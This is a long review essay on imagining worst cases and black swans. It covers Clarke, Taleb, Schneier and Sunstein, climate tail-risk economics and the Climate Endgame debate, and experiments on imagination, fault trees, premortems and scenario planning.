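Another reason to imagine the worst is that society keeps creating dangers that are missing from the historical record. In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke cites the pools that hold spent fuel beside nuclear power plants, which could not have caused a disaster sixty years earlier because they did not exist. People have also crowded into tall buildings, into canyons that naturally burn and onto exposed coasts, so even a long and accurate record of past losses would understate the damage the same storm or fire could do now.

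Clarke's everyday examples are less convincing. Airline passengers know that a crash is unlikely and what would happen if the plane got into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and Clarke says it is reasonable to worry about both. But they still board, so the odds decide the matter. People also buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today. However, insurers know death rates well, and a small chance of a large loss is a good reason to buy insurance on any standard theory of probability. Possibilistic thinking adds something distinctive only when nobody can estimate the odds.

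### What imagining might achieve

Defenders of imagining the worst make at least three claims, which need different evidence. One is that imagining an event turns a black swan into a grey one or, in Barth and Schreft's terms, moves the event from the unknown unknowns to the known unknowns. This is almost true by definition, but it achieves little by itself because the planner still has no estimate of how likely the event is.

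Another claim is that people can prepare for consequences without knowing the cause. A hospital needs backup power if the grid fails for six months, whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. Clarke argues that undertakers become critical infrastructure in a severe flu epidemic, because a city that cannot bury its dead quickly has a second crisis, and that first-grade teachers become critical if a toxic cloud drifts towards a city during school hours. Clarke concludes that resources should go to the local level, since in a plane crash the real first responder is the passenger in the next seat.

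This is the strongest of the three claims because it depends least on foresight, and it comes closest to Taleb's recommendation of robustness. Taleb observes that people don't need evidence that a gun is loaded to avoid playing Russian roulette, since the possible consequence is reason enough. But preparing for consequences helps only to the extent that different disasters share them. Generators, for example, are little use in a pandemic that keeps nurses at home but leaves the grid running.

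The remaining claim is that people who practise imagining disasters adapt faster to a disaster they had not imagined, which Clarke discusses as "cognitive resilience". If this is true, even a scenario that never happens is worth writing. Only experiments can test this psychological claim, and neither Kahn's arguments nor Clarke's examples do so.

### Taleb's objection to scenarios

Taleb objects to scenarios built on a theory that merely seems to make sense, as well as to those that copy the past. His deeper objection is that extreme events have no typical size, so no single scenario can represent them. By his figures for stock returns and other economic data, losses worse than 5 units (roughly, 5 times an ordinary move) average about 8, those worse than 50 average about 80, and those worse than 100 average 250. A bank that tests itself against a loss of 50 has therefore prepared for only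 the mildest of the losses of 50 or more. Good surprises also have no typical size. Taleb reports that drug companies underestimated the sales of some of their successes by a factor of up to 22.

As a trader, Taleb filled spreadsheets with combinations of scenarios, probabilities and payoffs until he learned about power laws from Mandelbrot. He stopped because changing the tail exponent, alpha, produces the whole range of sizes at once. In publishing, for instance, lowering alpha from 2.3 to 2 triples the sales of books that sell more than a million copies. Varying alpha is a better way to explore how large a loss could be, but a power law doesn't describe what happens, to whom, or in what order, and a hospital needs to know those things to decide what to stock.

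Stephen Millett, a consultant who writes scenarios for companies, replied to Taleb in *In a fowl mood* (Millett, 2010), a review of the second edition of *The Black Swan*. He says Taleb did not discuss scenarios in the first edition, dismissed them rudely in the second, and seems not to know how the method has developed. Modern scenario work describes several alternative futures in words instead of producing a single number, and Millett says it has proved imaginative enough to recognise potential black swans. He also thinks Taleb underrates long-term trends, which persist because laws, institutions and habits do.

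Millett has a point about copying the past, since scenario writers are free to depart from it. However, he makes a living from the method, and the review does not name any black swan that a scenario recognised in advance. The review also does not address size. A "severe pandemic" scenario that fixes on one death toll has the same defect as a forecast of "a war". Kahn's practice suggests a remedy, because he asked his readers about several sizes of the same disaster, such as whether it could be acceptable to risk half a billion lives but not three billion. Taleb made a similar request in 1997, when he wanted risk managers to list their losses at different prices without attaching probabilities.

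### Schneier and Sunstein on overreaction

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking*, a 2010 essay, attacked possibilistic thinking by name. At a conference where panellists had described their nightmare scenarios, he said that his own was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, and he has four objections to it:

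- It counts what could go wrong with a decision but leaves out the rest of the costs and benefits.
- It requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible, which nobody can do.
- It can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy.
- It treats ignorance as a reason to act, because imagination fills in whatever people do not know.

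Schneier also thinks that worst-case thinking helps terrorists, since it produces a population that even a failed attack can frighten.

Clarke does not recommend acting as if the worst were certain, so part of this criticism does not apply to him. The third objection applies more widely, because inaction has worst cases too. When volcanic ash from Iceland grounded flights in 2010, letting planes fly risked a crash, and grounding them meant organs would not reach transplant patients. Comparing the worst case of each option settles such a choice only if one is clearly worse, and planners who examine the worst case of only one option have usually already made their decision.

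The work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes Schneier's worry more plausible. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give too little thought to how likely it is. He relies on an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid joining a study that might harm them. When the harm was losing $20, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the harm was a painful but safe electric shock, the probability affected their answers far less. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report a similar result for cancer from arsenic in drinking water. After reading a vivid description of the disease, people would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger.

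People also handle small probabilities badly when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which they offered about the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In another, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. People seem to sort risks into safe and unsafe, ignoring the safe ones and overpaying to remove the unsafe ones. A vivid scenario can make people see a risk as unsafe even though its odds have not changed. Sunstein adds that in some studies people became more worried after discussing a small risk, even when most of the discussion was believable reassurance. An exercise meant to produce sober planning could also make people more worried.

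Most of these studies asked people what they would pay, with no real money at stake, and Sunstein expects markets to reduce the neglect. He also concedes, in Clarke's favor, that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he adds that a vivid example can correct the opposite mistake, underreaction, because people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of a time when things went wrong. So whether a frightening scenario helps depends on whether its audience was overreacting or underreacting before, and a planner can judge that only with some idea of the odds.

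### A list without end

Nobody can prepare for every catastrophe people can describe. The publisher's description of Clarke's book lists a terrorist nuclear bomb in Times Square, a flu that kills more than fifty million people, an asteroid ten kilometres wide, and a single railway car of chlorine that kills seven million people near Los Angeles. Seven million is about two thirds of the population of Los Angeles County, so the chlorine scenario shows how easily an imagined disaster can exceed what its cause could produce.

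Combining hazards makes the list grow much faster. Twenty hazards make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and real disasters often come in combinations. Ranking the list by consequences alone does not help, because an asteroid strike will always rank above a flood.

A reader commenting on Schneier's essay suggested a partial answer. Many unlikely disasters share consequences with likelier ones, as a lightning strike does with an ordinary fire, so it can be worth preparing for a class of events when no single event would justify the expense. Another reader thought planners should also ask how well a precaution works and what it costs. Both suggestions shorten the list, but planners still have to judge likelihood to decide how much to spend on fires and how much on asteroids.

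### The wheel

Taleb has a more basic argument that some black swans cannot be foreseen. A Stone Age planner forecasting the future would have to include the wheel or miss most of what mattered. But anyone who can describe a wheel is already on the way to building one. So no one can forecast an invention in detail without having already begun to invent it.

The argument applies only to inventions, because describing an invention well goes a long way towards making it. Describing a tsunami, a flood or a bank run does not produce one. Even with inventions, the argument is a stronger objection to predicting the design than to predicting the effects. A Stone Age planner who had never thought of a wheel could still have asked what would happen if a rival tribe learned to move heavy loads ten times faster.

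This distinction is central to a recent dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said in a video that there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people by 2030. She argued that the concern assumes machines will soon build machines smarter than we are, and that nobody can say what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would have done it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, notes that her argument resembles Taleb's passage about the wheel, which he likes. But he says that Taleb was only calling for humility about predictions, while Hattiangadi uses the same idea to dismiss a risk altogether.

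Häggström, a mathematician at the same Stockholm institute as Hattiangadi, objects that nothing in her argument is specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology that does not exist yet. It would make economists' forecasts of long-run growth baseless, since they rely on future inventions. It would also mean that the physicist Ernest Rutherford was right when he said on 11 September 1933 that anyone looking to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, when nobody yet knew how to build an atomic bomb, Szilard and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter warning about one.

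The objection succeeds against the argument as Hattiangadi stated it. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to be unsure when it will arrive, but it doesn't justify confidence that it won't. Häggström's history does not show that superhuman AI is likely by 2030, and he does not claim that it does. On that question, he points readers to technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development. He adds that trial and error has worked well because others could learn from an inventor's fatal crash, but that it fails for a technology whose first serious accident might kill everyone.

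### Chichilnisky's axioms

If ordinary reasoning about probability neglects catastrophes, one response is to change the mathematics. Chichilnisky (2010), in *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans*, starts from monotone continuity, an assumption that the economist Kenneth Arrow used. Roughly, it requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better after the addition of a sufficiently unlikely disaster. Arrow saw that someone who prefers one cent to nothing must then also prefer one cent plus a small enough chance of death to nothing, which he wrote "may sound outrageous at first blush".

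Chichilnisky thinks some people won't accept a risk of death for money, no matter how small the risk is. She cites an experiment in which researchers offered people money to choose a pill at random from a pile that contained one lethal pill. Some agreed once the pile was large enough, while others refused however large it was.

She therefore proposes three axioms. Probabilities must be additive and continuous, they must be sensitive to frequent events, and they must be sensitive to rare ones. Standard probabilities satisfy the first two but not the third, because the chance of exceeding a size n shrinks towards zero as n grows. She proves that every probability W that satisfies all three has the form

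W(f) = λ × (ordinary probability of f) + (1 − λ) × (a term that depends on the extreme end),

where f is an event and λ is a number strictly between 0 and 1. In her main illustration, the last term looks only at what happens as x goes to infinity. If λ is 0.9, the event "x is greater than n" never has a probability below 0.1, however large n becomes.

This prevents anyone who accepts the axioms from neglecting the far tail, but the axioms do not determine λ, so two such people can still differ enormously about how much a remote catastrophe matters. The extra term also has no effect when the number of possible outcomes is finite. A pandemic, for example, can kill only a whole number of people up to about 8 billion, so Chichilnisky's probabilities for its death toll are ordinary ones. She presents the extra weight as an explanation of heavy tails, but a power law is an ordinary probability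 distribution, so by her definition it is biased against rare events. The theorem is a better description of people who refuse the pill at any odds than of the sizes of disasters.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, used ordinary probability to study risks when nobody knows the shape of the tail. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) shows that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens its tails. If outcomes follow a normal distribution but an analyst has to estimate its standard deviation from limited data, averaging over the possible values gives a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a normal distribution's.

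Weitzman combines this with the standard economic assumption that losses hurt more the poorer people are. In the usual formula, the harm grows without limit as consumption (what people have to live on) approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis gives no answer in this case, because its result depends on unlikely cases that the analyst would normally leave out.

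William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who has long modelled the costs of climate change, examined the theorem in a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He compares how fast the harm grows with how fast its probability shrinks as consumption falls. If r measures aversion to risk, halving consumption multiplies the harm by 2 to the power of r − 1. If very low consumption has a power-law tail with exponent alpha, halving the level makes it rarer by a factor of 2 to the power of alpha. The expected loss is therefore finite only if alpha is greater than r − 1.

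| With each halving of consumption | r = 2.5, alpha = 2.5 | r = 3.5, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows by a factor of | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Odds shrink by a factor of | 5.7 | 4 |
| Contribution to the expected loss | Halves | Grows by 41% |
| Total expected loss | Finite | Infinite |

Fat tails therefore produce the dismal result only if they are very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus also thinks the formula for harm is unrealistic near zero, because it implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid the smallest chance of extinction. His example is an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, the world should pay even if the odds of a collision are one in ten billion, which would make the expected number of deaths among people now alive less than one.

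Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect what a government does. He looked at past collapses in consumption, found that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, and concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun". But past collapses are weak evidence about a future one, for the same reasons that the turkey's record is.

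Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the formula. An infinite loss would also be useless to a planner, since any two policies that left some chance of ruin would look equally bad. This is a mathematical version of Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking. Weitzman's remedy is to put a finite price on the survival of civilisation, much as governments do for a statistical life. The best policy then depends heavily on that price, which nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus accepts the fairly modest idea that survives, which is that an analysis that cuts off the tail can be badly wrong, and that the analyst should check whether the recommendation changes as the cut-off moves outwards.

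Weitzman's climate estimates show how rough the inputs are. He pooled 22 published studies of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and took them to imply about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. When he allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, the temperatures at those same probabilities rose to 11.5°C and 22.6°C, which he rounded down to 10°C and 20°C. He called the numbers "wildly-uncertain" and said they were not based on hard science.

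### The "Climate Endgame" exchange

Weitzman's tail mostly concerned temperatures. In *Climate Endgame*, published in PNAS, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to study what extreme warming, which they define as 3°C or more by 2100, would do to societies, including whether it could cause global collapse or human extinction. They report that the yearly chance of maize losses above 10 percent in the four largest maize-producing regions rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C, and that few studies examine how such losses might spread through trade, conflict and finance.

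The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" gives reasons for studying worst cases that overlap with Kahn's. Some methods for deciding under uncertainty rank policies by their worst outcomes, so using them requires knowing those outcomes. The same is true of judging emergency measures. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, for example, might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse, because temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped. "Climate Endgame" also argues that knowing the worst can spur action, as research on "nuclear winter" did for disarmament in the 1980s. It proposes a special report on catastrophic climate change by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

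Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic climate scenarios deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. They counted how often the IPCC's recent reports on impacts mention each emissions scenario, and found that about half of the mentions were of the most extreme scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible. They argued that more emphasis on these scenarios could crowd out work on more likely futures. They also gave examples of harm from exaggerated catastrophes, such as the fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s that contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

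In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that an emissions scenario is not a study of catastrophe. They conceded that emissions as high as those in the extreme scenarios appear unlikely, although their own maps of future heat relied on one of them. But they said the same temperatures could still occur if the climate responded more strongly than expected, and that catastrophe could occur at lower temperatures if societies proved fragile. This is their best point, and it matches Clarke's advice to start from consequences. Many papers may assume very high emissions without examining what happens when several harvests fail at once.

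One calculation in the reply is less persuasive. Kemp and colleagues list five layers where disaster could occur: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of society, and how people react. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, they say, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5 percent. This is correct for independent layers, since 0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951. But the 99 percent is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that failure in a single layer is enough to cause catastrophe. They add that the layers are not independent, as if this raised the risk. With these numbers, dependence cannot raise the total above 5 percent, and it could lower it to 1 percent if all five layers failed in the same futures.

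The two sides also drew opposite lessons from history. Burgess and colleagues cited forced sterilisation as an example of what frightening scenarios lead to, while Kemp and colleagues cited nuclear disarmament. Neither side counted how often such scenarios led to good or bad policy, so the examples show only that both can happen.

Other critics feared that talk of collapse would make people give up. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, wrote that there is no strong evidence for this. Reviews of research on hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results, and in one study worry predicted support for climate policy better than hope did. That finding is about public support, but Kahn also feared defeatism among planners, who may decide that preparing is pointless if they believe nothing would survive.

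## What experiments show about imagining future events

Kahn and Clarke expected imagining a disaster to help people prepare, while Sunstein warned that it could make them overreact. Psychologists have tested related claims since the 1970s. Most of their experiments concern ordinary matters, such as elections, illnesses and cars that won't start, and measure what people think or choose soon after the exercise. None tests how well people cope with a real catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about preparedness.

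### Imagined events seem more likely

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments with undergraduates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, although the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined outcome, which made no further difference.

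Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when it comes to mind easily. Imagining a Carter victory gives no information about how people will vote, so the exercise must have shifted at least one group's forecast for no good reason.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe the same habit in judgments about death. They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The respondents' estimate was 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 99, and 3,283 for stomach cancer, which killed about 95,000. Tornadoes make the news, while stomach cancer rarely does. A related study of two newspapers found about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many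 people.

As an example of imagination inflating a danger, Slovic and colleagues give the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Leading researchers publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape from laboratories, and soon regretted it. The scarier the scenario, the more publicity it received, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

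Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) asked students to imagine catching an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the illness, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it less likely. People seem to take the difficulty of picturing an event as a sign that it is unlikely.

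An event outside everyone's experience is usually hard to picture, so a vague request to imagine a black swan could leave colleagues less worried than before. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture and can make it more convincing, even though each added detail makes the scenario as a whole less probable.

The effect sometimes extends to what people do. Sherman and colleagues recount an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. Subscribing to a pleasant service, however, is very different from paying for flood defences.

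### What people learn from experience

People would have less need to imagine disasters if experience taught them to take rare events seriously. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and six choices between gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew an outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

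| Gamble, and the sure alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |

The first row resembles a decision about insurance. Most students who read the odds accepted a sure loss of 3 points to avoid a possible loss of 32, while most of those who sampled took the risk. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues would expect if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

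Much of the explanation is that small samples are more likely to underrepresent rare events than to overrepresent them. Students made a median of 15 draws per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When people draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, about 39 percent see that outcome once or never, and 32 percent see it more than the expected two times. The imbalance is larger for rarer events. Someone who works for 30 years in a place with a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic flood has a 74 percent chance of never seeing one.

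Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error alone explains why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that it does, and that people weigh rare events normally once they have seen them as often as the odds predict. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. Repetition also seems to matter. People who repeatedly choose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to start with the sure loss, but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. A town that pays for flood drills every year without seeing a flood faces a similar choice.

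The experiment gives a reason for describing disasters to people who have never lived through one, since participants gave the rare loss more weight when it was described to them than when they learned about it from experience. But the descriptions included the true odds, which nobody knows for a black swan. The stakes were also only 2 cents a point, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare.

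### What a list leaves out

Risk planners often work from lists of what could go wrong. Engineers do this with fault trees, diagrams that split a failure into its possible causes and then split those causes further. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) asked whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete.

Fischhoff and colleagues showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, fuel, ignition, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two further groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. If these groups had noticed the omission, they would have moved the missing causes' share to "all other problems".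 The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
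| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Each figure in the last column is the sum of the shares that the full-tree group gave to the branches missing from the pruned tree and to "all other problems". Students who saw a pruned tree gave most of the missing share to the causes still shown. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. People judged a cause more important when its branch was split into two, even though the tree contained no new information about it.

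Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures suggest a larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same tree moved 16 percent. The groups were small, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

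Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people find it hard to think of causes the diagram does not suggest. They also found that uncertainty about which category a cause belongs to can add to the error.

Of these laboratory results, this one probably bears most directly on black swans, which by definition belong under "all other problems". A bank or ministry that lists ten threats may see those threats more clearly and still underestimate everything missing from the list. Adding an eleventh threat helps only with that threat. Planners could instead estimate the size of the remaining category separately, for example by counting how many past emergencies were on the list in use at the time. The experiments do not test whether that works.

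### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise for finding more of the ways a plan could fail before a team carries it out. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review. Once the team has learned the details of the plan, the leader tells them to imagine that it has gone ahead and failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. The leader then collects one reason at a time from each person until the team has recorded them all, and afterwards looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein argues that people with doubts often keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, and that the exercise makes finding faults part of the job.

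Klein supported the premortem with a now widely repeated claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent. He credited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but that paper did not test whether people's reasons were correct. Its experiments compared the number and kinds of reasons people gave for events set in the past or the future, and for events that were certain or only possible. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that certainty about the outcome mattered more than looking back on it. In a premortem, the leader announces the failure as a fact, which makes it both certain and past, so the finding fits the practice better than it fits the usual explanation, which credits hindsight.

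Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak, and compared a premortem with other ways of criticising the plan, such as listing its pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence the most. That is useful if people were overconfident to begin with, but the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked or whether people could improve it.

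Asking a team to list too many possible reasons for failure may backfire. In one experiment, people who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive judged themselves less assertive than people who recalled six, because finding 12 was hard. Similarly, a team that struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure may conclude that failure is unlikely.

A premortem draws only on what the team's members already know, so it can reveal a danger that one member has noticed and the others have not. That danger would have been a black swan for the others, because Taleb treats black swans as relative to what a person knows. A premortem has no obvious way to reveal a danger that nobody on the team has thought of.

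### Scenario planning and the story of Shell

Scenario planning asks people to write several different accounts of the future and test their plans against each one. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began using it in the 1950s. Kahn worked at RAND then, and the standard method still owes much to him. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted scenario planning in the late 1960s and made it famous.

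Before the price of oil jumped in 1973, Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, had described scenarios in which oil-producing countries raised it sharply. Shell responded well to the jump, and other companies wanted to know why. By 1981, 38 percent of the 1,000 largest US companies reported using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

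The usual account of Shell's success comes from Wack himself. It is a single case that became famous because it went well, and nobody counted the companies that wrote scenarios and gained nothing. More recent stories have the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, and the credit union survived when Enron went bankrupt in 2001. They could prepare for losing their sponsor without foreseeing the fraud at Enron. Clarke recommends this kind of preparation for consequences.

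Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, describe a typical version of scenario planning, based on Shell's. The consultants interview an organisation's leaders and study its history and surroundings. In a first workshop, participants list their industry's main uncertainties and rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. They then pick two that score high on both and use them as the axes of a two-by-two grid. A port might choose high or low trade and cheap or expensive fuel, which gives four futures to name. The consultants write a story about each one, and participants comment on how plausible the stories are. In a last workshop, participants work out how risky and profitable each option would be in all four futures.

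Two features of the method limit its use for black swans. Participants choose only two uncertainties for the grid from a long list, and they pick from the ones they already know. During the plausibility check, they are then encouraged to object to anything that sounds absurd. A scenario writer can choose not to object, and there are at least 23 ways to create scenarios, but a team that follows these steps is more likely to end up with grey swans.

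### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, which is well documented. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains some unknown number, the number falls outside the range 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Experts can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

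Two early experiments on whether scenarios help had opposite results. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that MBA students widened their ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues point out that only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and that the MBA students knew more about their topics. The experiments also measured different things, the width of a range in 1993 and confidence in a single number in 1996.

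Schoemaker attributed the wider ranges to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. People might think a strike followed by a price war and a collapse in profits more likely than a collapse in profits alone, and so stretch their estimate of how low profits could go. On this account, scenarios use one bias to offset another. The evidence for this account is weak. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) write in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither Phadnis and colleagues nor their own similar experiment reproduced the effect.

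Phadnis and colleagues studied experts rather than students. They ran day-long workshops for US transport agencies that were choosing what to build for the next 30 years, and invited company owners, transport executives and government planners, among others. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of employer. The experts discussed their own scenario in the morning and heard about all the others after lunch. They answered the same questions again after each session.

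At a state transport department, the experts changed 55 percent of 343 judgments by the end of the day, but the spread of confidence stayed almost the same. They were highly certain of 158 judgments before and 157 after. At an ocean port, they changed 69 percent of 285 judgments, and their average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Many individuals' confidence rose or fell, but the changes cancelled out.

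Neither workshop tested whether the experts had been overconfident, because nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. Unchanged confidence would be a good result if the experts were already well calibrated, but research on other experts makes that doubtful.

### Do scenarios change what people choose?

The same workshops give better evidence that scenarios change opinions. After the morning session at the port, the experts had changed 288 of 404 judgments. Of the changes, 63 percent favoured the investment when the expert's group had found it useful in its scenario, compared with 47 percent overall. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall.

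The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so the one they read gave them no information about the future, yet their advice about a real port shifted towards investments that suited it. This should worry anyone who plans with a single scenario. However, the scenario may not be the only cause of the shift. The group's votes determined which investments counted as useful, so experts may have stuck to what they had just said in front of colleagues. The experts who were certain of their views beforehand moved least, changing 37 percent of their judgments. If a black swan is most dangerous to people who are certain it can't happen, then the exercise has the least effect on the people who most need it.

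In a third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later what to build.

| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
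| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Flexibility is close to what Taleb recommends, because an agency can use uncommitted money in futures it did not foresee. But half the choices were still for the least flexible option. The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13, so the result is less certain than it looks.

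Experiments with control groups mostly used students. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated their own decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues add that students may not resemble executives, and that the task may not have resembled real planning.

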